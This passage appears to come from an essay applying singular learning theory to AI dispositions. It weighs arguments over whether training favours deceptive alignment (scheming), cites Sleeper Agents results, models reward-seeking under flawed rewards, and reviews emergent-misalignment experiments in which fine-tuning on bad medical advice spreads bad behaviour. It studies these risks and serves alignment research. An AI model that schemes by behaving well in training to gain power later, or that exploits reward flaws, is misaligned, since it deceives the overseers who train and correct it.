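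A harmful disposition could also appear early without being simple, if it reduced the loss a lot. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues worry about subgoals that are useful for almost any goal, such as gaining resources. Behaviour that pursues such subgoals may be so common in the data that learning it would substantially reduce a network's loss.

### Would a deceptive model be simpler?

An older dispute is about whether models will perform well in training in order to gain power later, which researchers call scheming or deceptive alignment. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Carlsmith estimated about a 25% chance of this if developers use standard methods to train goal-directed AIs that are sophisticated enough to scheme. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope put the chance that future AIs will spontaneously start scheming at perhaps 0.1% or less.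 Much of their disagreement is about what counts as simple and whether training favours it.

*How likely is deceptive alignment?* (Hubinger, 2022) makes the strongest case that simplicity favours deception. It divides a model into knowledge of the world, a planning procedure and a goal. It assumes that training is thorough enough for every remaining candidate to understand exactly what the developers want, so the candidates differ only in their goals. An honest model has to contain the intended goal or a reliable pointer to it, and either takes a longer description the more complex that goal is. A deceptive model can have any long-term goal, however simple, and work out for itself that behaving well in training will help it reach that goal later.

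Belrose and Pope object to a related argument, that training will probably find a goal that leads to scheming because there are so many such goals. They point out that the same reasoning implies that networks will never generalise. For example, a network trained on 992 four-digit addition problems could fit them perfectly and give any answers at all to the other 100 million or so. Almost all the functions that fit the training problems are useless on new ones, yet trained networks do learn to add.

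Hubinger replied in the discussion of their essay that they were counting the wrong things. A short rule leaves more of a program's bits free than a memorised list does, so a random program is more likely to implement the rule. Suppose it takes 40 bits to specify the honest goal, 30 bits to specify that a goal is long-term, and 20 more to pick a particular long-term goal. The simplest deceptive goal then takes 50 bits, 10 more than the honest one. But any choice of the last 20 bits gives a deceptive goal, so a random string is about 1,000 times as likely to give some deceptive goal as to give the honest one. Hubinger argues that we should expect deception because networks learn simple rules instead of memorising.

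This version of the argument has a rough counterpart in singular learning theory. If many long-term goals lead to the same behaviour in training, parameters that only select among those goals can vary without changing the loss, so they add nothing to λ. But parameters needed to plan the deception would add to λ. We can't determine which effect is larger in a real network by counting bits.

Belrose and Pope doubt that arguments about programs for idealised computers apply to neural networks, and think the known biases of networks support the opposite conclusion. Networks tend to learn functions that change slowly with the input, while a deceptive model has to change its behaviour abruptly when subtle cues indicate that it could escape. The strength of this objection depends on how the network represents those cues, as with the even numbers earlier.

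Murfet (2024), in *Simple versus Short*, gives a reason to be cautious about both sides' intuitions. The learning coefficient depends on more than program length, and can be lower for instructions that a program can recover from misreading. Murfet also speculates that an agent that controls its environment might correct its own errors in a similar way and so use a simpler policy. If so, simplicity in the theory's sense could favour goal-directed behaviour for a reason unrelated to how briefly we can describe the goal.

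### A saving of 50 parameters

In *Simplicity arguments for scheming*, Carlsmith estimates how much complexity a deceptive model could save by having a simpler goal. The model still needs concepts such as honesty and reward to understand what its developers want, so it can save only on specifying which concept is its goal. If the model has about 10¹⁵ concepts, 50 bits are enough to give each one its own label. At one parameter per bit, the saving is at most about 50 parameters, or one twenty-billionth of a trillion-parameter model.

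Carlsmith concludes that the advantage is probably very small. It is small as a share of the model's capacity, but the posterior depends on differences in free energy. Fifty parameters add at most 25 to λ. With a trillion data points, log n is about 28, so the deceptive model's free energy could be lower by up to 690, which would be decisive if everything else were equal.

But almost any other difference could cancel this advantage. The honest model would need a loss only about a billionth lower per data point. Carlsmith also notes that the extra reasoning involved in scheming may need its own parameters, and 50 would be enough to remove the advantage. To determine which model is simpler, researchers would have to measure differences far smaller than current LLC estimates can detect in large models.

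Hubinger expresses the problem in bits. If training favours deception by 10 bits, developers might overcome that fairly easily, but 10,000 bits might require a fundamental change in how they train models. Hubinger considers the true figure unclear. For comparison, a free energy difference of 690 is about 1,000 bits.

Simplicity may also matter less than speed. A deceptive model needs extra computation to infer what its developers want and why it should comply for now. Hubinger agrees that a preference for fast computation would favour honest models, but expects developers to move away from it because it makes models generalise worse. Carlsmith thinks this extra computation probably matters more than the simpler goal.

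Hubinger's separate argument about the path of training does predict an order. A network first acquires rough proxy goals, then improves these goals and its knowledge of the world together. It probably understands its training before its proxies match the intended goal. Turning a proxy into a long-term goal would then be a short step to high performance, because the model could use what it knows about training to score well. Correcting the proxy would take many steps with diminishing gains. This argument depends on gradients and on which step improves performance fastest, so it could be right even if the deceptive model had the higher λ.

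There is some evidence about scale, but it concerns deception that researchers deliberately trained into models. In the same discussion, Hubinger cites the "Sleeper Agents" experiments, in which further training removed deceptive reasoning from small models but not from large ones. A critic replied that the experiments test whether such behaviour survives further training, not whether it would arise on its own.

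### Several motives, one reward

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* applies similar reasoning to reinforcement learning. It describes three kinds of motivation that could earn the highest reward in a simple model of training. An AI could seek reward or something closely tied to it, it could scheme, or it could have a patchwork of narrower drives that together produce the rewarded behaviour. Since these motivations earn the same reward, other influences determine which one develops. For example, a single goal that covers every situation may need fewer parameters than a patchwork but take longer to run. The post gives no weights for these influences, so it doesn't rank the motivations.

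The motivation developers intended may not be among the three. If the reward is flawed, following instructions can earn less than exploiting the flaw. This is worse than the case Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues describe, in which enough data eventually favours the intended behaviour. Here, more training data favours exploiting the flaw.

*Physics of RL* offers a toy model of when explicit reward-seeking would take over. Let p be the probability that a model reasons about how to get reward during a training attempt. Its average reward is

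pS + (1 − p)L

where S is the average reward with such reasoning and L the average without it. At first S may be higher, but L rises as the model learns skills for each environment. If reward-seeking learned in one environment carries over to others, training in many environments strengthens it faster. It takes over above some critical number of environments, which is higher if p starts lower.

A simplified version shows why. Suppose reward-seeking carries over fully between N environments and the other skills don't carry over at all. While p is small, it grows at a rate of about

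dp/dt = N p² (S − L)

Reward-seeking then takes over if N times its total head start exceeds 1/p, with p at its initial value. If S exceeds L by 0.4 on average for 50 units of time, the head start is 20. Reward-seeking then needs more than 50 environments to take over if p starts at 0.001, and more than 500 if p starts at 0.0001.

Researchers could in principle measure these quantities early in training, so this model is closer to a usable forecast than the arguments about simplicity are. But the post tests it only in simulations, and recommends checking its assumptions in small language-model experiments before taking the details seriously. The model also has no complexity term. Its "prior" is how often the AI being trained already reasons about reward, whatever the reason.

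### Bad advice in medicine, or bad behaviour everywhere?

The most direct comparison of two dispositions in a language model concerns emergent misalignment. This happens when fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) on harmful examples from one area makes the model behave badly in unrelated areas. In *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) asked why models don't learn to behave badly only in the area the examples come from.

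A chat model fine-tuned on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general questions. Misalignment still spread after good advice on other subjects was added, even when only a sixth of the data was bad advice. When the bad advice was diluted enough to stop the spread completely, the model gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

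They succeeded by adding a penalty for changing the model's answers outside medicine. The resulting models gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and no misaligned answers to the general questions. They could now compare the narrow solution with the general one in three ways:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Scale the fine-tuned change up or down and measure the training loss | The general solution reached a lower loss, usually with a smaller change |
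| Add random noise to the change | The narrow solution's loss rose faster |
| Remove the penalty and continue training | The narrow models became generally misaligned |

The results were similar for three types of fine-tuning, from a single added vector to a larger change in the weights. They are good evidence that general misalignment is the easier solution for this model to learn and keep. But they don't demonstrate a loss–complexity tradeoff, because the general solution had the lower loss on the medical data. If it is also simpler, a Bayesian learner would favour it at every sample size.

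Oddly, a model trained to misbehave everywhere fits bad medical advice better than one trained to misbehave only in medicine. One explanation from the post's discussion is that the narrow model has to detect whether each question is medical. If it puts only 95% probability on a question being medical, it also puts only about 95% on giving bad advice, which adds about 0.05 to the loss at the point where the answer becomes good or bad advice. The general model can give bad advice without this check. Another reader pointed out that the penalty could have raised the narrow model's loss, since training no longer minimised the loss on medical advice alone. The first two tests can't distinguish between these explanations.

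The two tests also don't measure the LLC. The size of the change would affect the free energy through the prior, as a lower-order term. The noise test depends on how steeply the loss rises, so its ranking can be the opposite of the ranking by λ, as in the earlier example of steep and gentle directions.

The results also depend on what the model learned before fine-tuning. It seems to have already had a broad concept of bad behaviour, which a small change could activate. Soligo and colleagues don't know why pretraining produces this concept. A network trained from scratch on bad medical advice wouldn't have it to reuse, so the general solution might not be simpler for that network.

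*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) tested whether changing the learning-rate schedule could avoid the problem, using 29 schedules on one model and one type of harmful data. None gave better general alignment with a similar or lower training loss. This fits the finding that the narrow solution has a higher loss, but it doesn't show that complexity is the cause.

### Choosing data to shape a disposition

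Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues propose a science of "patterning", in which developers would choose data so that a particular structure forms inside a model. Under the free energy formula, a change to the data can work through each solution's loss, its λ, or both. Adding cases that a bad rule gets wrong raises that rule's loss. Changing λ in a chosen direction is harder, since nobody has a general method for predicting how λ depends on the data.

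Experiments on emergent misalignment suggest possible forecasting methods. *Flamingos among other things reduce emergent misalignment* found that misalignment spread less when simple system prompts, instructions that precede the conversation, were added to the harmful training data. This may be because the prompt gives the model an easy cue for when to misbehave, which makes a narrow rule less complex. *Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment Through the Lens of Data-Mediated Transfer* (2026) found that misalignment appears more readily when the training and test prompts are similar in underlying structure, and when prompts leave more room for coherent harmful answers.

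Whether misalignment is narrow or general also depends on the number of distinct examples. Soligo and colleagues got narrow misalignment by training repeatedly on very few examples, about four for their smaller weight change and 15 to 25 for the larger one. These models gave bad medical advice much less often, and some gave all their misaligned answers in Mandarin. The effect of the number of examples resembles the earlier result that memorising is simpler than a general rule only when the list is short, except that here the general rule is the more harmful solution.

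### How much of a ranking exists?

The cheese-seeking agent's dispositions at its three stages have been ranked by estimated LLC, but even in this case the estimates don't predict when the agent moves from one stage to the next. For language models, the medical experiment ranks one pair of dispositions, using measures other than the LLC. For deceptive and honest models, there are only arguments, and they support different orders.

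Comparing the medical models by their LLCs would be difficult, because λ is defined at a minimum of the loss. The narrow models became generally misaligned as soon as training continued without the penalty, which suggests that they were not at a minimum of the loss on medical advice. Researchers could instead estimate both LLCs on a mixture of bad medical advice and good advice on other subjects. The narrow rule would have the lowest loss on that mixture, but the general models could then lower their loss by changing, so they might not be at a minimum either.
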